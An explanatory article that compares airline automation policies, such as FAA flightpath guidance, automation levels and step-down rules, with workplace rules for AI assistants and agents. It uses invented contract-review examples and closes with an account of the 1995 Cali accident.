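# Airline automation policies as a model for workplace rules on AI assistants and agents

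## Airline automation policies and the proposal to copy them for AI

An automation policy is an airline's written rules on when and how its pilots use automatic systems and when they fly by hand. Automatic flight made airliners more precise and cheaper to run, but it also created new risks. Crews could misread what the equipment was doing, rely on it for too long, or lose their skill at flying by hand. Offices that give their staff artificial intelligence (AI) now have some of the same worries, and a few writers have suggested that they learn from the airlines. The office counterpart is the AI-use policy, an organisation's written rules on how its staff may use AI assistants and AI agents. An AI assistant answers, drafts or advises and leaves the action to the user, while an AI agent takes actions itself, such as editing files, sending messages or running code.

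### The systems and the rules for using them

Four systems provide most of the automation in an airliner. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to reach or hold whatever the pilots have selected, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, does the same with engine power. The flight director puts guidance bars on the pilot's main display that show how far to pitch and bank. It doesn't move the controls, but the pilot can follow the bars by hand. The flight management system is an onboard computer that stores the route and calculates the aircraft's horizontal and vertical path. The autopilot can follow that path, which many navigation displays draw as a magenta line.

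Each system has several modes, and a crew that mistakes one for another can crash the aircraft. In January 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but they had selected a different mode and the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, several times too steeply (Gawron 2019, *Automation in Aviation*). The two displays looked very similar, and the crew did not notice in time. The design of the systems made such errors easy. Vakil and Hansman (2000, summarised in Gawron 2019) counted the independent paths through the automatic systems of four Boeing types and surveyed 93 pilots. The pilots identified the mode changes with the most complex logic as troublesome.

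In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes what rules for cockpit automation should contain. Flightpath management means planning, carrying out and checking the aircraft's path and energy (its speed, height and thrust taken together), by hand or with automation. The FAA asks airlines to start from the principle that managing the flightpath is the first priority of everyone in the crew. Each pilot must also know where the aircraft is and where it should be, and must be fully capable of flying it there manually.

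The airline then writes procedures to fit. It divides the work between the pilot flying, who controls the path, and the pilot monitoring, who checks it, and specifies what the pilot monitoring must call out and when that pilot should take over. It advises crews on which combinations of systems suit which situations. It also names suitable occasions on ordinary flights for manual flight, in which the pilot physically controls pitch, roll, yaw or thrust with some or all automatic systems off. It tells crews when to make a reasonableness check, a quick test of whether a result looks right given other available information. The FAA expects each airline to adapt all this to its own aircraft, pilots and safety data and to revise it regularly. The agency is wary of policies that sort the combinations of systems into fixed levels of automation, on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic.

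According to the FAA, a policy that deals only with the use of automation can shift responsibility for the flight path onto the automation, when it should stay with the pilots at all times. On this view, the pilot flying is controlling the aircraft whether the autopilot is on or off. This reason for building the policy around the path instead of the equipment bears directly on office rules. Procedures can also cause harm themselves. One airline required an announcement to passengers as the aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet, which drew one pilot away when new altitude clearances and radio frequency changes were likely. The airline noticed the problem when it reviewed its procedures and dropped the requirement.

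### How airlines came to write them

Engineers automated parts of flying long before anyone wrote a policy about it. Hiram Maxim patented a device to steady an aircraft in 1891. By the 1970s researchers were asking what the pilot's job had become. Edwards, whose papers Gawron reviews, complained in 1976 that designers tended to automate whatever they could, whether or not it was desirable. A year later he listed questions that designers should ask. One was what would happen to pilots' manual skills if they practiced only occasionally, particularly if they had never flown older aircraft for long. Another was whether pilots would control the aircraft worse when an equipment failure suddenly forced them to take over.

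In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt chiefly with industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more reliable an automated system is, the less practice its operator gets and the more training the operator needs. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the system and takes over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use and a current understanding of what the process has been doing, which someone who has only been watching may not have. Watching is also hard, because people attend poorly to a display on which almost nothing happens. If the computer decides faster or on more evidence than a person can handle, the operator cannot really check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge added that the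 automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

People can end up without a skill in two ways. Deskilling is the loss of an ability someone already had because a machine now does the work. Failed skill formation is never acquiring the ability. The second applies to the pilots Edwards described who had never flown older aircraft, and to Bainbridge's next generation. A rule that only tells people to keep in practice does little for those who never learned the skill.

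The complaint got its popular name in 1997, when Warren Vanderburgh, a captain at American Airlines, gave pilots a lecture on "children of the magenta line". He meant pilots who followed the coloured line on the navigation display and had grown weak at flying, and at keeping track of where they were, when the line was of no use. The computer-security specialist Rudis (2025) retells the story in *Children Of The MagentAI* and treats the loss of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009 as the most studied confirmation of Vanderburgh's diagnosis. In that account, the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, pilots without recent practice at manual flight at high altitude made the wrong inputs, and the aircraft stalled. The accident fits the diagnosis but supports it less clearly than the retelling suggests, because the crew were also confused about what the automatic systems were doing. One accident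 also cannot show how much of the trouble came from faded skills and how much from skills the pilots had never been taught.

Regulators meanwhile worked from larger collections of cases. An FAA team reported in 1996 that crews had weaknesses in managing automation and in keeping track of the aircraft's situation. A joint working group of authorities, industry and researchers then brought that report up to date. Two bodies had set the group up, the Performance-Based Operations Aviation Rulemaking Committee and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, and people usually call its work the PARC/CAST report. It appeared in September 2013. Gawron quotes its list of vulnerabilities:

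- pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene;
- they still confuse autopilot modes;
- the growing use of automation that handles information may bring errors and confusion;
- they still make mistakes in programming and using the flight management system.

Only the first of these is the magenta-line problem of fading skill. In the other three, people misunderstand or misinstruct a system that may be working exactly as its designers intended, and more hand-flying would not obviously fix that. AI rules that addressed only fading skill would leave out these three problems.

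The working group recommended new guidance, and in 2014 the FAA set up a committee on airline training. The committee began issuing recommendations on flightpath management the next year, and in November 2022 the agency gathered them into Advisory Circular 120-123, described above. The circular does not have the force of law. It describes one acceptable way to meet the training regulations, and an airline may propose another. Separate regulations do require some of what it covers, including training pilots in manual flying and monitoring. The circular is for airlines and charter operators that fly jets with more than one pilot, and for training centres. The FAA based its advice on accidents and incidents that poor flightpath management caused or contributed to.

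Airlines kept automation and wrote rules for using it, and nobody in this history proposed removing it. In 1980, Wiener and Curry credited automation with reducing fatigue, relieving pilots of small errors and handling routine work more precisely. In the same period, they listed false alarms and lost manual proficiency among its problems. Gawron reports that pilots surveyed by Australian investigators in the late 1990s did not think automation had gone too far, although they complained that they did not always know what the autopilot was doing and that boredom had put some of them to sleep.

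### When a policy causes dependency

A working paper for the Assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation, also addressed the question through pilot training. It proposed that ICAO examine whether licensing requirements and airline training prepare new pilots to serve as co-pilots, and develop recommendations for maintaining manual flying skills. It proposed that member states identify automation dependency and act against it. The work on training would go to a new panel on personnel training and licensing, which an ICAO meeting had already recommended in July 2019.

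The FAA based its advice on accidents and incidents, but dependency is hard to measure from them. Investigators write a report because something happened, so the reports contain little information about how often equally dependent crews land without trouble. Readers must often infer a crew's dependency from what it did or failed to do.

An automation policy could even cause the dependency it ought to prevent. If an airline tells its crews to use all available automation whenever they can, each flight may go more smoothly. Over a few years, though, the rule would remove nearly every chance to fly by hand, and a pilot who switched off the autopilot to practice would be breaking the airline's instructions. The same policy document could also require pilots to maintain their manual skill.

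Airlines therefore have no single automation policy for an office to copy. A company that copied the first one it found might end up with just such a rule. The FAA expects even airlines to fit their policies to their own aircraft and pilots.

### What an office has instead

An ordinary AI-use policy resembles a company's rules on e-mail or cloud storage more than an airline's automation policy. It typically names the approved tools, forbids staff to put confidential or personal data into any others, and requires a person to review AI output before relying on it. It may also require staff to disclose that they used AI, and it holds the employee responsible for the result. Some employers add rules for particular uses, such as hiring. These provisions are sensible, and they deal mostly with access, confidentiality and blame.

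A hypothetical example illustrates the difference. A company has a team of twelve people who review contracts before it signs them. They use an AI assistant that drafts clauses and flags risky ones, and an AI agent that can send documents to the other side and file them. Under the company's policy, which is a typical one, employees may use only approved tools and may not put client data anywhere else, and a person must review everything before it goes out.

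Suppose, in the same invented case, that a supplier's contract limits the supplier's liability in a definition near the back, where it is easy to miss. The assistant flags two other clauses but not this one. The reviewer, who has read eight contracts since the morning, easily fixes the two flagged clauses and approves the document, and the agent sends and files it. Everyone has followed the policy, because the tool was approved, the data stayed where it belonged and a person reviewed the text. The mistake is an example of automation bias, which means following an automatic aid's wrong advice or, as here, missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. The rules required human review, but no one had told the reviewer how to review a document that a machine had already checked.

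An airline-style policy that followed the FAA's approach would have focused on that moment. It would have described how to check the output, who else should review it, when to stop using the assistant, and how reviewers keep their ability to read contracts without it. It would also have started from the contract. The FAA's warning about rules that deal only with automation applies almost unchanged to the invented company, whose policy is about AI tools and addresses whether the contract is sound only in a line about review.

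Airline rules also rely on conditions that the contract team lacks. An airline writes rules for a known type of aircraft and for pilots it has trained on that type, and it can say fairly exactly what each mode does. The contract team's assistant has no display showing which mode it is in, and it may behave differently after its supplier's next update without anyone on the team being retrained. Pilots can also compare the aircraft's path with the path it should follow, whereas two good lawyers may disagree about the right wording of a clause.

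### Who has proposed the transfer

The comparison predates current AI tools. In a 2015 article in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, the security expert Dan Geer compared automation-dependent pilots to security analysts who spent their time managing alerts from automatic detection systems and did not develop their own expertise. Rudis, who summarises Geer's article, extended the comparison to generative AI in a self-published white paper of December 2025 about cybersecurity and software development. The white paper draws parallels in how people rely on automation, how well they understand the system they are using, and the economic pressure to adopt it. Rudis, who does not argue against AI, argues that aviation combined automation with human expertise by deliberately addressing dependency, and that other trades can do the same before a crisis forces them to.

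Some of the evidence in the white paper only weakly supports its analogy with pilots. Rudis cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 84 per cent of developers were using AI tools or planned to, while 46 per cent distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33 per cent trusted it. Wide use does not prove dependency, and one would hardly expect distrust from children of the magenta line, though people who say they distrust a tool may still accept its output when they are tired. He also relies on a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks. METR measured how long the tasks took with and without AI. It did not test whether the programmers had become worse at working alone, so the trial does not support the comparison with pilots.

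Rudis concedes two differences between aviation and AI. Aviation adopted automation over decades, while AI has spread through software work in a few years. Dependency in aviation became visible through dramatic accidents, but in technology he expects a gradual loss of competence that may become apparent only when the AI fails or proves inadequate. The second difference matters more than he acknowledges, because airline rules grew out of accident reports.

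The analogy and a shared worry about dependency are not enough to determine which airline rules would also work for AI. The invented company has one reviewer on each contract, while an airliner has two pilots, so a practice rule might suit the contract team and a monitoring rule might not.

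## Levels of automation and levels of AI permission

Some airlines have organized their advice on automation into levels, from hand-flying at the bottom to fully automatic flight at the top. Pilots can learn such a scale in a few minutes, and researchers have proposed similar ones for AI agents. The FAA now advises airlines to name only the lowest and highest levels and otherwise explain which systems suit which situation, because pilots switch the systems on and off separately. People can also delegate the parts of a job to AI separately, so an office that sets levels for AI use runs into the same problem.

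### American Airlines' three levels

The class that Vanderburgh gave at American Airlines in 1997 taught a ladder with three levels. Air Facts' *Stepping down in automation* (2020), an article by John Bone, who flew the Boeing 757 for 18 years, lists them:

- Level 1: the pilot flies the aircraft by hand.
- Level 2: the pilot uses the flight director and autopilot modes for a short time, for example to hold a heading or a rate of descent.
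- Level 3: the flight management system commands the autopilot for hours at a time.

Vanderburgh combined the ladder with a step-down rule, under which the user switches to less automation, or none, when a stated condition occurs. His condition was that things were going wrong or getting complicated.

Bone describes an aircraft descending along its stored path when a controller changes the route. If the pilot starts typing the new route at once, the autopilot will probably end up in a mode that only holds the nose at a fixed angle. Bone would first select a rate of descent, and a heading if necessary, before typing the new route. This middle level gives the crew time to reprogram the aircraft while it does something simple. For a traffic alert that calls for evasive action, or a last-minute runway change with the airport in sight, he would skip the middle level and fly by hand.

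Vanderburgh's group had analysed accidents, incidents and violations and blamed 68 per cent of them on mismanaged automation. That finding supports teaching pilots to choose their systems well, but it does not show that a ladder of automation levels is the best way to teach this. Bone gives no figures for what happened after the class.

The ladder has spread beyond American. The research organisation MITRE reports that some operators recognise only three levels, and its list matches Vanderburgh's almost word for word. A pilot who commented on Bone's article described an employer that defined the levels differently. Its first level was raw data, meaning basic instruments without guidance, the second added the flight director, and the third added navigation by the flight management system. The airline left the autopilot out of its definitions because crews might or might not use it at any level.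 A pilot who hand-flies a stored route by following the guidance bars would therefore be at level 1 on American's ladder and level 3 on the other airline's.

A flight school's version shows a worse problem. University of Dubuque's *Automation Management* (2015) describes four levels for student pilots:

- Level 1: autopilot off, no guidance from the flight management system.
- Level 2: autopilot on, no guidance from the flight management system.
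- Level 3: autopilot off, with guidance from the flight management system.
- Level 4: autopilot on, with guidance from the flight management system.

The school's four levels are the four possible combinations of two switch settings, ranked in order. A student who moved down from level 3 to level 2 would have to turn the autopilot on.

### The research scales

Researchers had proposed scales with more levels well before Vanderburgh's class. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of underwater vehicles, described ten ways to divide work between a person and a computer. In the version that later writers usually quote, the person does everything at level one. At levels two to four the computer offers a full set of options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it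 gives the person a limited time to veto. At level seven it acts and must then inform the person. At level eight it informs the person only if asked, and at level nine only if it decides to. At level ten it acts and ignores the person.

This scale mostly measures how much chance the person has to object. The difference between the fifth and sixth steps matters a lot in practice, because if the person does nothing, the action is stopped on the fifth step but goes ahead on the sixth. MITRE describes another scale that makes the same distinction and calls the two arrangements "consensual AI" and "monitored AI".

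Such a scale is awkward to apply to a whole aircraft because different systems can be on different steps at the same time. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010), an article on how airline pilots cope with automation, uses an eight-step scale and places cockpit automation near the middle, on the step where the system acts and then must inform the person. That fits the autopilot. The flight director only suggests, so a pilot who follows it by hand with the autothrottle on is using a lower step for steering and a higher one for thrust.

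Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with this in 2000 by separating four functions that a machine can take over:

- information acquisition, such as collecting readings of position and speed;
- information analysis, such as predicting whether the aircraft will reach an altitude in time;
- decision and action selection, such as choosing a route around a storm;
- action implementation, such as moving the control surfaces.

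Each of the four functions can have its own level of automation, so a system has a profile of four settings. For example, a system may collect and analyse data without human help while a person alone chooses the action. Two systems with quite different profiles might have the same average level.

In *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a US National Research Council panel had already recommended something close to this. It called for reliable, high-level automation for specific functions, namely acquiring, integrating and presenting information and helping controllers make decisions. It singled out aids for keeping aircraft apart as especially important in the near future.

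Automation scales work better on small units. *Situation Awareness and Levels of Automation* sorts the individual autoflight modes of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner into a theoretical scale. A single mode does one job in one way, so it can reasonably have one level, but problems arise when a policy assigns one level to everything that is running.

### Why the FAA moved away from levels

The FAA makes this objection in paragraph 4.2.2 of its 2022 circular on flightpath management. It grants that levels may help people communicate, but notes that pilots select the autopilot, flight director, autothrottle and flight management system independently and in different combinations, which do not fit a simple hierarchy. Policies should therefore give pilots strategies for choosing a suitable combination, and should not rigidly define any levels except the highest (everything on) and the lowest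 (everything off). The FAA also wants pilots to have flexibility in unusual situations that no checklist covers.

The circular lists five combinations as examples of what airlines should let pilots practise:

| Flight director | Autopilot | Autothrottle |
|---|---|---|
| On | Off | On |
| On | Off | Off |
| Off | Off | Off |
| On | On | Off |
| Off | Off | On |

The FAA counts all five as manual flight. Even in the fourth row, where the autopilot steers, the pilot controls engine power by hand.

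Three systems that are each on or off give eight combinations. One combination is plainly less automated than another only if every system that is on in the first is also on in the second. All off is therefore below flight director only, which is below flight director with autothrottle. But flight director only and autothrottle only cannot be ranked, since each has something the other lacks. Adding one system at a time, from all off to all on, covers only four of the eight combinations. A ladder must either leave out the other four or rank them arbitrarily, as the flight school did. Modes add even more combinations.

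Pilots use combinations that a ladder of automation levels would leave out. Bhana surveyed 273 pilots at one large airline, and one described flying a Boeing 737 with the autopilot engaged and the flight director off, steering through the control wheel, because it demanded more attention. Others kept the autopilot on but chose a rate of descent instead of the computed descent path. The comments came from experienced volunteers, and Bhana did not measure whether their methods worked better. They do show that pilots adjust systems one at a time, for reasons that have little to do with automation levels.

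Partial automation can also be dangerous in a way that its level does not show. The Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore (CAAS) describes a crew who make a control input that would have been right with the autopilot disengaged. If the autothrust is still on, in a mode that does not support that input, the aircraft may end up on the wrong path or at the wrong speed. A rule that told the crew to go down a level could put them in this position if they turned off one system and forgot the other.

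CAAS also reports on a Commercial Aviation Safety Team review of 16 airline automation policies. The most common instruction was to use whichever level of automation "will best support the desired operation of the aircraft". CAAS considers that workable if crews understand what the automation does. The instruction gives little help to crews who don't, and CAAS names inadequate knowledge of the systems as one of two root causes of trouble.

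Regional safety guidance from ICAO (2022) is milder than the FAA's. It accepts that some airlines define levels but treats a definition as inadequate without advice on how to choose between them. The choice should depend on the task, the phase of flight and the time available. An airline could follow that advice and keep all its levels, whereas the FAA would have it drop the middle ones.

"Full automation" would also have meant different things on different aircraft, even in one airline's fleet. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Approach-and-landing Accident Reduction Tool Kit* (2000) distinguished three generations of flight guidance then in service. The oldest only partly linked the autopilot and autothrottle and could navigate automatically only in the horizontal plane. The newest could manage both the horizontal and vertical path throughout the flight.

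The FAA's objection is an argument about how pilots work. The paragraph that makes it cites no comparison of airlines with and without ladders, so it does not prove that ladders cause accidents. Industry guidance has nevertheless moved in the same direction. In 2016 the FAA's committee on airline training, ACT ARC, noted that the few airlines with published automation policies had not focused them on managing the flight path. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, organised its *Flight Path Management Recommendations* (2026) around the flight path. The document defines a manoeuvre by the path the crew want, whether they fly it by hand or with the automatic systems.

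In 2025 the FAA went a step further, in a document that also covers drones and new kinds of aircraft. FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) starts from the principle that designers automate particular tasks and not the aircraft as a whole. It sorts each automated task into one of four categories:

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot supervise? | Can the pilot do the task? |
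|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it helps the pilot | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all conditions | No | No |

These categories are still ranked, but they apply to one task at a time. The last column, which records whether a person could do the task, distinguishes the framework from Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The FAA uses the category to decide how reliable the system must be and what the pilot must be qualified to do. Pilots' proficiency in a task also depends on how often they perform it, according to the framework. If an agent filed every document for so long that no one in an office remembered how, the office could move from the third category to the fourth without deciding to.

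### Autonomy levels for AI agents

Most proposals for AI agents have begun with a single scale of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the first level, the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At the second, the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent. At the third, the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences. At the fourth, the user is an approver, whom the agent involves only when it is blocked or the action is risky. At the fifth, the user is an observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can give a very capable agent little autonomy. It also suggests that an outside body could issue certificates stating an agent's level.

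*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses between paths, at the third it chooses which tools to use, and at the fourth it decides whether to continue with further steps. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

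The two ladders can rank the same agent very differently. An agent that writes and runs its own code but needs the user's consent for each command is at the top of the second ladder, which is based on what the model controls, but well below the top of the first, which is based on what the user controls. A company policy that said "level 4 agents only" would have to name the ladder, and even then it would not specify which of the agent's tasks the level covered.

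Neither ladder records whether the user could do the work without the agent. A user who approves everything might be an expert or might never have learned the job. In a workplace, that difference determines what happens when the agent is unavailable. The FAA's categories include this distinction.

The FAA's framework also asks designers to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant", which the agency believes give people a wrong idea of what a system can do. The term "AI assistant" is now too common for an office to avoid, but a rule that grants permissions needs to state what the software may do, because the term doesn't specify it.

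### Permission settings in agent products

Agent products let users set limits directly, and the settings of two widely used coding agents show the ladder and its alternative side by side. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code in 2025 listed four main permission modes:

- in plan mode the agent could read and analyse files but could not change them;
- in the default mode it needed permission before using a tool that could change something;
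- another mode accepted edits to files without asking;
- the last mode skipped the permission prompts altogether, and an organisation's administrators could disable it.

These form a fairly good ladder. Users and administrators could also write separate rules to allow, refuse or require approval for particular tools and even particular commands. A company could let the agent edit files freely but forbid it to delete them or contact outside servers.

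OpenAI's Codex, as documented the same year, had two permission settings. The sandbox setting determined whether the agent was technically able to only read files, write within the project folder, or access everything. The approval setting determined when it had to stop for the user's consent. The two settings were independent, much as the autopilot and autothrottle are, so an agent could have narrow access and never ask, or wide access and ask often. OpenAI also offered presets that combined common pairs of settings under names such as "read only" and "full access", so a user in a hurry could still choose a single level.

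Neither setting controls how well anyone checks the work. A user who must approve every command may start approving without reading, and the prompts then give the user more to monitor without adding much protection. A sandbox, by contrast, limits what the agent can do even when the user is tired.

ACT ARC distinguishes the manufacturer's design policy, which covers what the systems can do, from the airline's operational policy, which covers how and when its pilots use them. Permission modes are design policy, so a company that adopts the maker's default settings as its AI-use policy still has no operational policy. The settings also focus on programming, where the risky acts are running commands and changing files, but an agent that handles contracts can do serious harm by sending one correct-looking e-mail.

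### The contract team writes a ladder

In the invented company, the twelve-person contract team might first write its rule as five levels:

| Level | What the AI may do | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Reads, drafts, sends and files without AI |
| 2 | The assistant answers questions about the contract | Finds the risks and drafts the changes |
| 3 | The assistant also flags risky clauses and drafts replacements | Accepts, edits or rejects each suggestion, then sends and files |
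| 4 | The agent also prepares the sending and filing | Approves each action before it happens |
| 5 | The agent also sends and files without approval | Reads the record afterwards |

Under the rule, level 4 is normal, and reviewers go down a level when they doubt the AI's work. The rule fits on a card, and a new employee would understand it.

In the invented example of the supplier's contract, the assistant did not flag a limit on liability that sat in a definition. Suppose the reviewer becomes uneasy about the assistant's work and goes down to level 3. The agent no longer prepares the e-mail or the filing, both of which it was doing correctly. The assistant still flags two harmless clauses, and the reviewer may still look only at those. The ladder removes functions in order from the top, and the fault was lower down. To remove the flagging, the reviewer must go to level 2, which also takes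 away the drafting and all of the agent's help.

In a second invented case, no level fits. The team receives its first lease for a laboratory, a type of contract on which nobody has tested the assistant. It makes sense for a reviewer to look for the risks without AI and for the agent to file the signed lease as usual. But level 1 forbids the agent from filing the lease, while level 4 permits the assistant to flag the risks. Any level the team picks will therefore either waste time or lead the team to rely on the assistant where it has least reason to.

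Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's functions explain why. Retrieving the contract and its earlier versions is information acquisition, and flagging clauses is analysis. Choosing whether to accept the supplier's terms is decision selection, and sending and filing are action implementation. The five levels assume that a team which trusts the AI with action must also trust it with analysis. That is backwards in this office, where filing is easier to get right than finding a risk. Checking complicates this further because it applies to every function. The team can delegate or keep each check, such as whether the right document came back from the archive, whether the list of risks is complete, or whether the e-mail went to the right address.

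### The same rule as a table

The team could start again with four permissions. "Off" means that a person does the task without AI. "Suggest" means that the AI produces a proposal and a person decides what to do with it. "Approve" means that the AI does the task once a person has agreed, and "report" means that it does the task and a person can read the record. The invented rule then becomes:

| Task | Routine contract | Unfamiliar type of contract |
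|---|---|---|
| Collect the contract and earlier versions | Report | Report |
| Flag risky clauses | Suggest | Off until the reviewer has listed the risks, then suggest |
| Draft replacement wording | Suggest | Suggest |
| Decide whether to accept the terms | Off | Off |
| Compare the final text with the approved text | Suggest | Suggest |
| Send to the other side | Approve | Approve |
| File the signed copy | Report | Report |

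The table now has a column for the laboratory lease, and the reviewer who doubts the AI's flagging can turn it off without changing the permissions for other tasks. Seven tasks with four possible permissions each allow 16,384 combinations. The table contains two that the team has thought about, which is roughly what the FAA means by strategies for particular situations.

Each row of the table can be reasonable while the overall arrangement is not. The FAA framework warns that the combined complexity of all the automated tasks can become a serious risk, since the pilot has to manage the whole operation. In the contract team, the assistant might flag, draft and compare while the agent prepares the e-mail, leaving the reviewer to make several small decisions without ever reading the whole contract. The team therefore needs a rule below the table requiring one named person to read all of a contract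 before it goes out, whatever the assistant flagged. This rule concerns the contract, as the FAA's rules concern the flight path. It would also have applied to the missed liability definition, which the table alone would not have caught because the supplier's contract looked routine.

The table also requires someone to decide which column a contract belongs in, and a hurried reviewer will be tempted to call everything routine. Pilots make a similar judgment when they decide whether a situation is unusual, but they are trained to do so and have a second pilot who can disagree with them.

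### What a ladder does better

A ladder of levels is useful because it gives everyone the same words. If a captain and co-pilot have learned the same ladder, the captain can tell the co-pilot to go down a level in three seconds instead of explaining modes. The FAA concedes that levels may help people communicate, and it still accepts the highest and lowest levels. An order to switch everything off also leaves no doubt about what is running. The contract team would want that order too, for when the assistant produces nonsense and nobody yet knows why.

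The invented ladder is also quicker to brief people on, because it has five lines while the table has fourteen cells and an extra rule. The twelve people who use the table daily will remember it, but a temporary reviewer who is there for a fortnight might not. The ladder can protect more, despite being less precise, if people follow it but would forget the table.

Levels are only partly useful for audit. A manager can check a single number quickly, and levels work well for setting a limit. A rule that nobody goes above level 4 prevents the agent from sending anything without approval, whichever other functions are on. The number is less useful as a record of what happened, because a manager can't tell from "level 3" whether the reviewer used the flags or ignored them. Aviation trainers also assess pilots' use of automation without a level. According to the *Human Performance Guide* (2023)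 from CAE, a company that trains pilots, ICAO treats managing the flight path with automation as a separate competency with six observable behaviours, including using the appropriate systems. An instructor has to watch the pilot and judge the choice of systems, which takes longer than reading a number.

For the contract team, a mixed rule would probably work best. The company would set a maximum permission for everyone and keep one word for "all AI off". Within that maximum, it would assign each task one of the four ranked permissions. The agent's record would have to note the permission in force for each task, because a manager investigating a bad contract will want to know whether flagging was on when the reviewer read it.

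## When to step down to less automation

The contract team's table of permissions lets a reviewer turn off the assistant's flagging but gives no condition for doing so. Airline step-down rules state a condition and also put the crew's next actions in a fixed order. The order matters because an aircraft keeps moving while its pilots work out what has gone wrong.

### The order of the steps

In paragraph 4.3.2.1 of its flightpath circular, the FAA describes what a crew should be able to do when an automatic system does not respond as intended. Whoever notices the problem tells the other pilot, so that both understand the situation. The crew then return the system to its previous state or disengage it before they analyse the problem and choose another way to fly. The same steps apply if a system engages in the wrong mode or disconnects by itself.

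Pilots can act without first proving a fault. The FAA uses the term "unintended autoflight state" for any mismatch between what the automation is doing and what the pilots want. A broken sensor or a typing error can cause one.

ICAO's *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation*, a sample airline policy for national authorities to adapt, adds a step between disengaging the automation and analysing the problem. Pilots who are unsure of the modes should not let the aircraft continue on an unstable path while they try to correct the settings. They should move to a more direct level of automation, or to none, until the aircraft is back on the path and speed they want, and can then start switching systems on again. Crews in doubt about path or speed should not reprogram the automatic systems. Thailand's aviation authority, CAAT, recommended the core of this policy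 to its airlines in *Guidance Material for Mode Awareness and Energy State Management* (2023).

Airbus puts the rule more bluntly in its *Operations Golden Rules*, a briefing note last revised in January 2004, under the heading "When things don't go as expected, Take over". If the aircraft leaves the desired path or targets "and time does not permit analyzing and solving the observed behavior", the crew must "revert without delay", either from the stored route to targets they select themselves or from those targets to hand-flying.

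Airbus's condition about time allows a crew at cruising altitude to investigate a small oddity before changing anything. ICAO's sample has no such condition. Airbus's version is more practical on a quiet flight, but it relies on the crew to judge how much time they have, which a confused crew may misjudge.

In a later seminar presentation, Airbus (2017) divided the rule between the two pilots. The pilot flying changes the level of automation or reverts to manual flight, while the pilot monitoring questions, challenges and, if necessary, takes over. The FAA similarly wants airlines to specify how far the aircraft may stray before someone intervenes, what that person must call out, and when one pilot may take control from the other. It gives the example of the "two-challenge rule", under which one pilot takes over if the other doesn't respond properly to two challenges.

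The evidence on changing levels is less encouraging. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team studied 50 cases for the report that ICAO's sample draws on. No crew returned the aircraft to the desired path in good time, and crews who changed the level of automation often made matters worse. The review can't show how often stepping down works, because crews who recovered quickly would probably not have been included. It does suggest that switching levels is useless if the crew understand the new level no better. ICAO's sample therefore advises a "better (usually lower) understood" level.

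### Advice to use more automation

Some of the same documents also advise pilots to use automation when things go wrong. Airbus recommends using the autopilot and autothrust, if available, in abnormal and emergency conditions to reduce the workload of the pilot flying. If the autopilot disconnects by itself, ICAO advises the crew to engage the second autopilot immediately.

The two kinds of advice are compatible because they address different sources of workload. If an engine fails and the autopilot still holds the correct path, flying by hand would take attention away from the engine. If the crew are busy programming the automation or trying to understand it, using more of it adds to their workload. *Cockpit Automation*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, makes a similar distinction by phase of flight. The flight management system greatly reduces workload in cruise, but reprogramming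 it for a late route change near an airport can overload the crew. In that situation, the article recommends simple modes first, as Bone does.

If the first autopilot disconnects, switching to the second helps when the fault is in the first one, but is of little use when both depend on the same bad data, as they did on Air France Flight 447.

### Cali, 1995

On the night of 20 December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali in Colombia. The official *Cali Accident Report* (Aeronautica Civil, 1996) reconstructs the crew's actions from the cockpit recording and flight data. At 21:36 the controller offered them a different runway. The captain accepted and asked for a lower altitude, which left the crew little time to study the new approach. That approach began at a radio beacon called Tulua, which the aircraft was about to pass.

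One of the pilots then tried to set a direct course to another beacon, Rozo, which the approach chart labelled "R". Typing R into the flight management system brought up twelve beacons but not Rozo, which the database stored only under its full name. The pilot chose the first one, Romeo, about 132 miles away near Bogotá. The aircraft turned left and flew east towards mountains for about a minute, still descending. American required its pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before such a change, but the crew did neither.

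At 21:38:49 the first officer asked where they were, and seconds later where they were heading. The captain did not know. The crew had now noticed and discussed the problem, but they kept working through the flight management system. The captain went on looking for Tulua, which was by then behind them, and at 21:40:49 he was still offering to enter it into the computer. They also turned right to get back to the runway's extended centreline, which put a mountain in their path. The ground proximity warning sounded at 21:41:15, almost two and a half minutes after the first officer's question. The recording ended 13 seconds later. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

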